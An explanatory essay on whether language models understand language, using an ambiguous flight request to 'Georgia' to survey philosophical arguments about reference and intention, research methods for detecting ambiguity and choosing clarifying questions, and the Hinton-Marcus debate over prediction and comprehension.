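Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that history matters, but emphasise the history of a model's internal states. They start from the premise that a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. A neuron that responds to edges in a visual scene does make a mistake if it fires when no edge is there, because evolution selected it for detecting edges.

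Training also selects among a model's internal states. Learning to predict text seems to give them only that job, but as Millière and Buckner explain the argument, post-training on human preferences favours replies that meet standards involving the world, such as factual accuracy, and so favours the internal states that help produce them. A state that helps a chatbot name Georgia's capital then has the job of tracking a fact about Georgia, and has failed if the chatbot names Kutaisi. On this account, a chatbot that handles only text could have grounded representations, while a model that also processes images might not. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounding is enough for understanding.

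Søgaard replies with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is already so good at dialogue that training it on feedback changes none of its weights. Call the original A and the resulting chatbot B. If only chatbots have referential semantics, then B's words refer and A's do not, even though the two models are identical. Now suppose someone puts both online and people make copies, and copies of the copies. Søgaard finds it absurd that some of these identical files would contain a model that understands language and others would not, depending on which original they came from.

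The case is less decisive than it looks. A perfectly forged banknote is identical to a real one, yet most people accept that only the real one is money. Søgaard also allows that chains of communication help fix what names refer to, so identical models could use "Georgia" to refer to different places if they came from communities that used the name differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not draw the line quite as sharply as the example requires. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they allow that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

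The case does show a drawback of their view. If reference depends on history, testing a model or examining its insides cannot show whether its words refer. That gives anyone who thinks of understanding as an ability or an internal structure a reason to doubt that understanding requires this kind of reference.

A more practical doubt is whether feedback changes the model enough. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that training on feedback mainly adjusts a model's outputs and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways without it. If so, most of the internal states that help a chatbot get facts about Georgia right existed before anyone rated its replies.

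### Whether words need an intention behind them

"Georgia" has two chains behind it, one leading back to the country and one to the state. Inheritance can explain how the word could refer to either, but not which one a particular output is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from this kind of problem. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone's intentions fix it, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. They conclude that what models produce has no meaning.

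To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

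The same goes for words that need a standard of comparison. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall only if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age. By this reasoning, when a chatbot lists "cheap" flights without being asked to, nothing determines which prices count as cheap.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that neither a person nor a model can use a word meaningfully without an intention, even a word like "Tbilisi" that is hardly ambiguous. Their reason is that no string of letters has a meaning of its own, since infinitely many possible languages could give it one. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention settles which variety they are speaking. The speaker need not be aware of this intention. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal and another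 for the equipment, and her intention to talk about the animal consists in the first concept, not the second, having led her to say "bat".

This step is less convincing than the case of the bat. People's intentions may have given "Tbilisi" its meaning without each later use requiring a new intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the copier intends nothing, because the copy preserves what Carson meant. But they deny that models preserve meaning in this way. They argue that if English words had wildly different meanings but all the statistical patterns in the text stayed the same, a model would learn exactly the same thing, so it is not sensitive to meaning.

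But if words changed meaning, the patterns in text would probably change too. If "Georgia" and "Peru" swapped meanings tomorrow, people would start writing that Tbilisi is the capital of Peru, and a model trained on the new text would learn something different. What people write depends on what their words mean, so a model sensitive to those patterns is at least indirectly sensitive to the meanings.

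### Whether models have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise. Developers train models to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next token. Tokens often don't match units of meaning such as words. And a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside it could determine which one an output is about.

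The last reason is true only of the first stage of processing. Schüle explains that current models represent a word differently depending on its context, as with "play" in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Millière and Buckner likewise describe each token's vector as generic at first and then refined layer by layer. A model could therefore be in different states when it writes about bats in a cave and bats in a pavilion.

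If the first of these states leads the model to write "bat", it resembles what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an intention in Sita's case. They could reply that vectors, like letters, can be interpreted in endless ways, so such a state is not yet a concept of the animal. But this reply raises the symbol grounding problem again, and their argument would then depend on showing that a model's internal states are not about anything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute.

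Writers also disagree about what an intention to communicate involves. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) contrast two views in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had no such intentions because it had no goals or motivations and could not take part in activities with a shared purpose. Attah replies that models may have them in a weak sense that requires only some freedom within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a rich range of possible outputs is enough for an intention to communicate.

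### The externalist and conceptual-role replies

A committed externalist can reject the first premise. Cappelen and Dever hold that reference does not require intentions or other attitudes. They propose that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this gives the wrong referent for shared names such as Muhammad. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, but the main source of its information under that name is a famous boxer. The proposal then implies that the chatbot is talking about the boxer.

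That is a serious problem for a theory based only on training. It is less serious if the conversation also counts, since what the chatbot writes about the customer comes from his own messages and account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow something similar for people. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat and repeats it without knowing which kind was meant, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. A chatbot that repeats a traveller's "Georgia" might borrow its meaning in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that borrowing requires an intention to defer to the other speaker, but Koch and Pepp dispute that requirement.

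Supporters of conceptual-role semantics reply that at least some words need no outside connection. Someone disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer A from "A and B", means *and* by "and", so a model that follows these rules would too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks the circuit means *and*. In their view, the rules give "and" a meaning only if the sentences it joins already have meanings, and a model's sentences do not.

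This reply works against someone who tries to explain the meaning of "and" by itself. But Piantadosi and Hill would explain the meanings of all the words together, by their place in one large web, and a circuit has no such web. To rule out this explanation, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely instead on the point that a structure of any size can be interpreted in more than one way.

They still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and are useful. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. For example, a chatbot may answer that a bat can fly when someone asks whether any mammals can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false, and may learn something true as a result. A passer-by would read the sentence about the bat in the same way if an ant happened to leave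 a trail in the sand that looked like it.

A traveller could likewise read the model's "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" as a question, pick one and get a useful list of fares. But an ant's trail would not then list fares to the chosen city, so even if the reader supplies the meaning, something about the model has to explain why its replies keep fitting the conversation.

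## How a model comes to guess, ask or offer choices

Part of the explanation lies in the process that produces the replies. Researchers know some of its steps well and can only infer others.

### From the request to the first words

When a traveller types "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon", the software around the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the traveller doesn't see. It may also add earlier messages and saved facts about the traveller. The model predicts the first token of its reply from all of this text, including the request.

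Suppose the reply's first word has a 0.7 probability of being "Here" and a 0.2 probability of being "Do" (invented figures). If the software picks "Here", the reply will probably go on to list flights. If it picks "Do", the reply will probably become a question, and after "Do you mean" the names "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" become much more likely. The software often picks partly at random, so the same model can guess on one run and ask on the next.

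Training sets these probabilities, and the rest of the input shifts them. A system prompt that forbids questions makes "Do" less likely, and an earlier message about living in Armenia makes Tbilisi a more likely destination.

All of this is well established, because developers built the software and can read off the probabilities. It is much harder to know what happens inside the model between the request and the first token. The model may register both Georgias, judge which is likelier, and settle on a type of reply before it settles on the words. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues model chatbots in roughly this way, as first drawing a strategy such as answering or asking and then writing a reply to fit it, but they don't claim to have found such a step inside one. The model might instead ask "Tbilisi or Atlanta?"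 because similar requests in its training text were followed by similar replies. To find out, researchers have to look for signs of ambiguity in its internal activations.

### Detecting ambiguity, then asking

Developers can also build the steps deliberately, in software outside the model. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), short for "clarify if ambiguous", did this with two versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

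Their software first gave the model five sample questions, each labelled as ambiguous or not. For example, "Where is the multinational corporation based?" was labelled ambiguous, and "In which city were Rotary Clubs set up in 1905?" was not. The software then added the user's question, followed by "This question is ambiguous:", and measured the probability that the model's next token would be "True". If the probability was high, the software added a sentence announcing a clarifying question and let the model continue. Once the user had replied, the model answered the original question with the whole exchange in its prompt.

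To test CLAM, Kuhn and colleagues made 200 pairs of trivia questions, each with a precise version and one that lacked a detail. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model, which was given the precise version, played the user. On their own, the models rarely asked for clarification, and a general instruction to ask about ambiguous questions made little difference. With CLAM, they answered far more of the questions correctly and seldom asked about questions that were clear.

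So a model could label a question ambiguous and still answer it as if it were clear when given only the question. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that this was because few conversations in its training data contained clarifying questions, but they did not test this. The model can be credited with judging whether the question was ambiguous and writing the clarifying question, but a rule in the software made the decision to ask.

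### Measuring doubt about what the user wants

A label of "ambiguous" or "not ambiguous" doesn't show how likely each reading is. Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" does not typically mean Boston, Georgia. A chatbot that asked about every possible reading would be tiresome. Asking is also pointless if the model couldn't use the answer. If a traveller asks for a flight to Georgia and the model has no information about flights to Tbilisi, confirming that they meant the country won't help it find one.

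A method therefore has to separate doubt about what the user wants from the model's ignorance of the answer. Ordinary measures of a model's uncertainty mix the two. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, tries to isolate the first by having the model play the user:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It answers that question ten times as a user might, with some randomness.
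3. A second, smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The software computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread.

The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero if every answer falls into one group, and for two groups it peaks at 1 bit when they are equal.

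In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, the task was to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The model asked what type of trunk was meant, and 60% of its simulated answers described the back of a car, while 40% described a storage chest or suitcase, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For the request "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users wanted the awards she won and 20% the nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. A 60–40 split between Atlanta and Tbilisi among simulated travellers would also give 0.97 bits, while a 95–5 split would give only 0.29. The software asks about the requests with the highest entropy, and how many it asks about depends on how much interruption the user will tolerate.

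Zhang and Choi scored several methods on how well they identified requests where clarification would improve the answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. INTENT-SIM came first in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. The tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2, and newer models may be better at simulating the user.

A deeper limitation is that the model generates the simulated users, so their answers reflect the model's predictions of what people mean, and real people may differ. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that what people mean also depends on when and where they ask. If a traveller in Yerevan and one in Alabama made the same request, the entropy would be the same for both unless the software included their locations in the model's input.

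### Choosing the question

INTENT-SIM uses the first question the model writes, whereas the method in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) compares several questions before asking one. The model samples possible solutions to the task and writes a set of candidate questions. The software then works out how each question's possible answers would divide the solutions, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty on average. If all the solutions are equally likely, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the answers.

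Suppose the model has found eight flights, four to Atlanta and four to Tbilisi. Asking "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" divides them evenly and gains 1 bit of information. If only one flight arrives before noon on Friday, asking whether the traveller must arrive by then gains 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually rule out just that flight. Asking the traveller to choose from a list of all eight gains the most, 3 bits, but the traveller has to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues favour questions that have only a few possible answers and divide the solutions evenly.

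This explains why a short list of choices is often a good reply, but not how an ordinary chatbot comes to write one. Kobalczyk and colleagues designed the method because they suspected that models were worse at producing good questions than at producing solutions. In a game of twenty questions and in programming tasks, questions chosen by the method narrowed down the possibilities better than questions the models chose directly.

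### Readings the model doesn't know

All these methods can find only the readings that the model can produce. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, build this limit into their definition of ambiguity. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model knows and can give. Their example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", has a world ambiguity of two, because the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. For a model that knows only the 2016 film, its model ambiguity is one.

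To estimate the second number, their method, CircleClar, repeatedly prompts the model for every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" The model then answers the new question several times. If it reliably gives the original answer, CircleClar counts that answer as part of the model's knowledge. CircleClar recovered the models' sets of answers better than any rival method in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set. Larger models generally covered more of the alternatives, but even the best fell well short of the full set.

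When a model guesses without mentioning other meanings, there are at least two possible explanations. If a user asks for flights to Georgia and the model lists flights to Atlanta, it may have treated the country as an unlikely meaning, or it may not connect the name with the country at all. The second explanation is hard to believe of any current chatbot in the case of Georgia, but it is plausible for a name shared by two villages.

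Tang and colleagues count two readings of a question as one if they have the same answer, which departs from the linguists' notion of ambiguity. The question "Does Georgia have a coast?" has a world ambiguity of one because the answer is yes for both the country and the state, although the word "Georgia" still has two referents. This measure is useful for deciding whether a chatbot should ask which Georgia the user means, since the user gets the right answer either way. It is less useful for deciding whether the model noticed that the word was ambiguous.

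### Requests with no fixed list of readings

Some requests have no fixed set of possible meanings. If the traveller asks for a "pleasant" flight, they could care about legroom, the number of stops or the departure time, and may not have decided which. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such descriptions "soft". They built a system that helps people turn soft descriptions of texts, such as "original", into something a computer can measure.

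To decide whether to ask, the system has a language model write ten ways of judging the description, then scores from 0 to 100 how much they differ in meaning. At 65 or above, it asks a clarifying question before doing anything else. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a measure and then asks. At 30 or below, it proposes a measure and invites suggestions.

The system's scores matched people's judgements fairly well. Holter and colleagues gave 62 people descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Each person explained how they would interpret some descriptions and rated how soft others were. People varied more in how they interpreted the descriptions rated as softer (a correlation of 0.73), and the system's scores correlated similarly with the ratings (0.74).

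But it was hard to tell whether two interpretations meant the same thing. Two researchers independently grouped people's interpretations by meaning. Their estimates of the number of groups differed by at most one for 70% of the descriptions, but they often disagreed about which interpretations belonged together. Their agreement on the groupings was 0.24, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance.

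Holter and colleagues' system might ask someone who wants novel research papers whether they mean novel methods, a novel application or novel findings. The question has the same form as "Tbilisi or Atlanta?", but the traveller already had a place in mind, whereas this reader may never have thought about kinds of novelty. If so, offering the choices helps create the preference that the system is asking about. Holter and colleagues recognise that too much guidance can steer people towards the system's own categories.

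### When asking pays

Even when a request clearly has two readings, asking takes the user's time. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) model how people decide whether to ask in terms of expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

In their model, a person is unsure which goal g the other person has, and can give one of several direct answers r. Each answer has a payoff U(g, r). The regret of an answer is the gap between the best possible payoff for that goal and the payoff the answer gets:

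Regret(g, r) = max U(g, r′) − U(g, r)

where the maximum is over all the available answers r′. To get the expected regret, they take the answer r* that looks best at the moment and average its regret over the goals, weighted by their probabilities:

ExpRegret(r*) = Σ P(g) × Regret(g, r*)

For the flight request, let a list of flights to the right Georgia be worth 1 and a list for the wrong one 0. A full answer covering both is worth 1 minus a penalty, because the traveller has to read through flights they don't want. Suppose the traveller means Atlanta with probability 0.6 and Tbilisi with probability 0.4, and the penalty is 0.3. Guessing Atlanta is worth 0.6 on average, so the full answer is better at 0.7. Its expected regret is 0.3, because it falls 0.3 short of the ideal value of 1 whichever place the traveller meant.

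| Probabilities of the two readings | Cost of a full answer | Best direct answer | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.3 | Cover both | 0.3 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.3 | Guess the likelier place | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | Guess the likelier place | 0.4 |

With these payoffs, the expected regret is always the smaller of two numbers: the probability of the less likely reading and the penalty for an answer that covers both readings. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if both numbers are fairly high. If one reading is nearly certain, the model can guess, and if covering both is easy, it can do that instead.

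Tsvilodub and colleagues don't assume that people ask whenever the regret passes a fixed limit. Instead, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (ExpRegret − c)))

Here τ sets how steeply the probability of asking rises with regret, and c is the level of regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or not. Fitting the model to people's choices gave τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. With those values, the probability of asking in the table's three cases would be about 61%, 39% and 69%. These percentages are only illustrative, since the choices were about matters such as ordering drinks, not flights.

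Those choices came from an experiment with 125 people. In one scenario, a customer walks into a bar and asks "What drinks do you have?" The bar has two kinds of drink, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four of each. Participants learned either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted one of them. They then chose whether to list everything, list only one kind, list only the other, or ask what the customer wanted.

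With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it led them to list every drink more often. Expected regret predicts this pattern. Versions of the model that left out either the burden of a full answer or the uncertainty fitted the choices worse. The full model didn't explain why unsure participants who listed one kind of drink tended to pick the kind mentioned last.

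A second experiment, with 120 people, tested requests for action. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or do something else. Other scenarios involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

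Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there was some uncertainty instead of none, but did not rise further when there was more. They rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be serious. The lack of a further rise with more uncertainty is slightly at odds with the model, because a guess among three cabinets is more likely to be wrong than a guess between two. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare actions. They did not fit their formula to this experiment, partly because it is unclear how to measure a broken door and a long answer on the same scale.

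A wrong guess does more harm when a chatbot is booking a flight than when it is searching for one, and it can't sensibly cover both readings by buying two tickets. If a ticket to the right Georgia is worth 1 and a ticket to the wrong one is worth −9, the same arithmetic gives an expected regret of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, for a 5% chance of error. That is ten times the expected regret for a search with the same doubt.

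All this describes what people do and what would be sensible for a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a language model computes regret. A model trained on conversations between people could learn by imitation to ask in many of the same situations.

### Why training can discourage questions

Post-training can push in the opposite direction, because the people whose ratings guide it often judge single replies. Herlihy and colleagues argue that this makes models short-sighted. A person rating replies to the flight request might compare a list of flights to Atlanta with the question "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" The list looks more helpful than the question, which looks like a delay, because the rater never sees what the traveller would have said next.

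With the values above, guessing Atlanta gets an average reward of 0.6. Asking gets no immediate reward, but the traveller's answer always leads to the right list. If the extra step reduces the reward by 0.1, the whole conversation gets 0.9. Training that scores only the model's first reply therefore favours guessing, although asking is better for the traveller.

Raters may also differ from users. They often can't tell what the writer of a request wanted, and Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that they may like longer, more detailed replies than users do. That would favour hedging, in which a model gives many answers for different circumstances. A hedging chatbot asked "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" might go through dress codes, fabrics and colours, when it could have asked what the person was wearing and what the dress code was.

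Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a conjecture. They found that GPT-4 tended to answer rather than ask even when requests lacked important details, but that doesn't show that the ratings caused this. A shortage of clarifying questions in the training text, which Kuhn and colleagues suspected, could have had the same effect, and both could have contributed.

If single replies are the problem, training can score later replies instead. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which the model writes a clarifying question, simulated users with different intentions answer it, and the model replies to each of them. The question gets credit if those later replies are correct. In tests on question answering, models trained this way did better than models trained on ratings of single replies. They could also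 learn to ask selectively, whereas a model that got credit for every question would question people whose requests were already clear.

Instructions can also change the behaviour without further training. In simulated requests for recommendations, Herlihy and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to ask about the most relevant missing details, when appropriate, improved results for incomplete requests. The benefit disappeared as requests became more complete. A similar instruction had barely helped GPT-3, so the effect probably depends on the model.

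### Rules and buttons

Developers now give detailed instructions about when to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec emphasizes what people intend because models increasingly take actions with real consequences, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's October 2026 announcement of the new version. The Model Spec also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and acts on that.

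One of its examples, which thezvi quotes, concerns a user who tells the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby. The model has access to an old email in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. According to the document, the model should ask before ordering whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than leave the note out or add it without asking. The request isn't ambiguous. The model should ask because a mistake could be dangerous, so a clarifying question isn't always a sign that a model has found two meanings.

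OpenAI's advice to developers who build products on its models favours acting more strongly. According to Search Engine Journal's November 2026 report *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable assumptions that can be reversed, state them and carry on. It should stop to ask only if it is blocked, the task has changed substantially or the decision belongs to the user, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. This resembles the reasoning behind expected regret, since a reversible mistake does little harm. Developers can replace the suggested instructions, so the same model might ask about Georgia on one travel site and guess on another.

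The guide also mentions a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with other work. Search Engine Journal reports that the developer's app defines this tool and displays the question. The model can write the question, but the app controls how it appears.

Chatbot products already differ in whether they guess, ask or offer choices. In October 2026, Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT, Claude a Gemini dostaly stejné neurčité úkoly. Jeden chatbot výrazně zaostal* reported on an informal test by Mahnoor Faisal, a journalist at the technology site XDA, who gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same five vague tasks. Asked to help choose between an iPad and an e-ink tablet, ChatGPT showed an interactive questionnaire. Asked for a company website, it built one immediately on its own assumptions, while Claude first asked about the business. One person's impressions of five tasks can't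 establish how these chatbots usually behave, but the report usefully points out that users judge the whole product. For example, one of Gemini's interactive features failed to load, which may have had nothing to do with the model.

Suppose a traveller types the request into a travel site and sees two buttons, "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta". The model may have offered both names without being told to. It may have been following an instruction in the system prompt to offer options whenever a place name was unclear. Or the site may have looked up "Georgia" in a database of airports and filled in the buttons before any language model read the request. The traveller would see the same screen in all three cases. An observer would need to know which instructions and tools the model had, and which words it produced, before crediting it with the choices.

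## The argument that offering the right choices takes comprehension

Suppose the observer checks and finds that the language model wrote "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" itself, without looking anything up and without any instruction to offer options. Many people would then say that it must have understood at least part of the request. There seems to be no published argument that goes from clarifying choices in particular to comprehension in a language model, but one can reconstruct it from claims that psychologists, linguists and AI researchers have made separately:

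1. A model answers an ambiguous request with good choices. Each is a real reading of that request, the difference between them matters to the user, and the list leaves out irrelevant readings.
2. If the request is new to the model, the model can't have copied these choices from storage.
3. The best explanation is that the model represents some of what the words mean and uses this to write the choices.
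4. A system that does this has some comprehension of the request.
5. So the model has some comprehension of the request.

Premise 3 is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose measles from a rash and a fever. Its strength depends on which rival explanations have been considered, and most critics of the argument propose a rival.

Premise 1 requires more than listing a word's meanings. "Georgia" is also a typeface and a woman's name, but neither is a sensible reading of a request about a flight. To leave those out, a system has to take account of the words around "Georgia". It also has to pick out the differences that matter to the request. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined when people ask for clarification while following instructions to build things out of blocks. Their questions had no strong correlation with ambiguity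 in the wording. People mostly asked when they were unsure about something the task depended on, such as a block's colour or position.

### What "some comprehension" covers

A model that answers "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon" with "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" must have registered that "Georgia" names two places, that Tbilisi is in one and Atlanta in the other, and that Georgia is the destination of the trip. It doesn't need to know what "cheap" means to this traveller, because the same reply would suit a request for a "luxurious" flight, or even a "florbish" one, which is a nonsense word. The reply can therefore show at most that the model grasps "Georgia" and the word's role in the sentence. Even that grasp might consist only of relations between words, which would be enough for inferential semantics but not for referential semantics.

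The argument also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, offering such choices is understanding. Its supporters can appeal to the view that meaning is use, because someone who separates the two uses of "Georgia" at the right moment is already using the word well. They don't need the premises about storage and internal representations. But people understand most requests without offering any choices, so offering them can't be all there is to understanding. In the weak version, which is more plausible, offering good choices reliably and for many kinds of request is one part of understanding.

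On the weak version, the choices are evidence of understanding. This requires only that a system with some comprehension is more likely to give the reply than a system with none. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | comprehension) / P(reply | no comprehension)

Suppose a model that understands both uses of "Georgia" would give this reply half the time, and a model that doesn't would give it one time in twenty (these figures are invented). The reply then multiplies the odds that the model comprehends by 10. Someone who thought comprehension as likely as not should now put the odds at 10 to 1, while someone who started at 1 to 1,000 should end at 1 to 100. They can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the model comprehends. Most of the criticisms claim that a model without comprehension is more likely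 to give the reply than it seems.

### Clarification between people

In human conversation, a well-aimed question is ordinary evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe conversational grounding as a process that continues until speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. In one recorded conversation, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Alan can tell from her question that something went wrong and roughly where. Clark and Brennan point out that a listener can understand one part of an utterance while having only heard another. "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" likewise signals a problem with one word and implies that there is none with the rest.

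Some questions reveal more than others about what the listener understood. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, or one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners used an open request such as "Huh?", a request about one part of what was said, such as "Who?", or a candidate for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" Dingemanse and colleagues say that a listener who asks "Who?" conveys that they grasped everything else.

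Listeners' choice of question also depended on how much they were likely to have heard. In noise, the estimated probability of an open request rose from 39% to 78%. This supports treating a specific question as a sign that the listener understood more. A clarifying question that offers choices resembles the candidate type, with two candidates instead of one.

Repeating a person's words is much weaker evidence of comprehension than offering the right choices. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle task in which a person described pieces for an AI model to place. The model sometimes just repeated an ambiguous description, which gave the person little evidence that it had picked the right piece.

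The comparison with people has a limit, though. Alan takes for granted that Barbara knows English, and uses her question to work out what she missed. Whether a language model understands any English at all is disputed. The research on conversation explains why specific choices are better evidence than "Could you tell me more?", but it doesn't show that a model needs comprehension to produce them.

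### Whether prediction forces understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate in physics, thinks that language models need comprehension because of how developers train them. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he agreed that chatbots are only trying to predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". To demonstrate, he gave GPT-4 a riddle in which the rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. By the same reasoning, a model will better predict what follows a request for a flight to Georgia if it keeps track of both the country and the US state.

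The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of neural networks, denies that good prediction implies understanding. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he argues that a person with a large enough database could do "a half decent job" of prediction by finding the most similar sentence and repeating what came next. He says he could do this with Ancient Greek without understanding any of it. He grants that language models do more than look things up.

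The two are partly addressing different claims, since Hinton's is about predicting the next word "really accurately". Someone with a database of Greek would do badly on a sentence with no close match in it, and Hinton's argument depends on such sentences. But Hinton doesn't show that understanding is the only way to predict them. The taxi-route model is a reason for caution, since 99% of its directions around Manhattan were accurate despite its impossible street map, according to Harvard's *Does AI understand?*. Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers who trained it, thinks AI systems apply countless memorised rules instead of working from a stable picture of the world.

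People may also manage with less than full understanding. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman reports that many of his contributions to research meetings come from loose association. A colleague's problem reminds him of a related one, and mentioning it often helps. Gelman finds this quite different from thinking a problem through, and suspects that Hinton is crediting chatbots with thinking when they may be making loose associations. However, even loose association seems to require some understanding of what the colleague said.

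Recent results make look-up a poor explanation of what models do now. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude announced a solution to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for 167 years, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*. The solution is roughly 250,000 pages long, and none of those pages were in any database. After OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics in October, Marcus (2026) suggested in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might owe its success to artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". The second explanation is hard to extend to the traveller's request, because no comparable program can check whether "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" is the right question.

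Marcus also argues from models' mistakes. In 2023, a model could learn that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Pfeiffer and fail to infer that she is his mother, and ChatGPT said that Marcus had a pet chicken called Henrietta. Hinton replies that people confabulate too, so false statements don't in themselves show a lack of understanding. He repeated this point at a conference in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026). In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus objects that people rarely invent things wholesale. But he allows that one might credit models with "some shallow level of understanding", and doubts only that they have deep understanding. The weak version of the argument claims little more than shallow understanding.

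### Whether the model could have copied the choices

Søgaard supports the premise about copying with an argument from limited memory. A model that had memorised all its training text could predict it perfectly. But models have too little memory for this, much as most people can't recall a sonnet word for word, so the models have to guess. Søgaard writes that "such guessing requires semantics."

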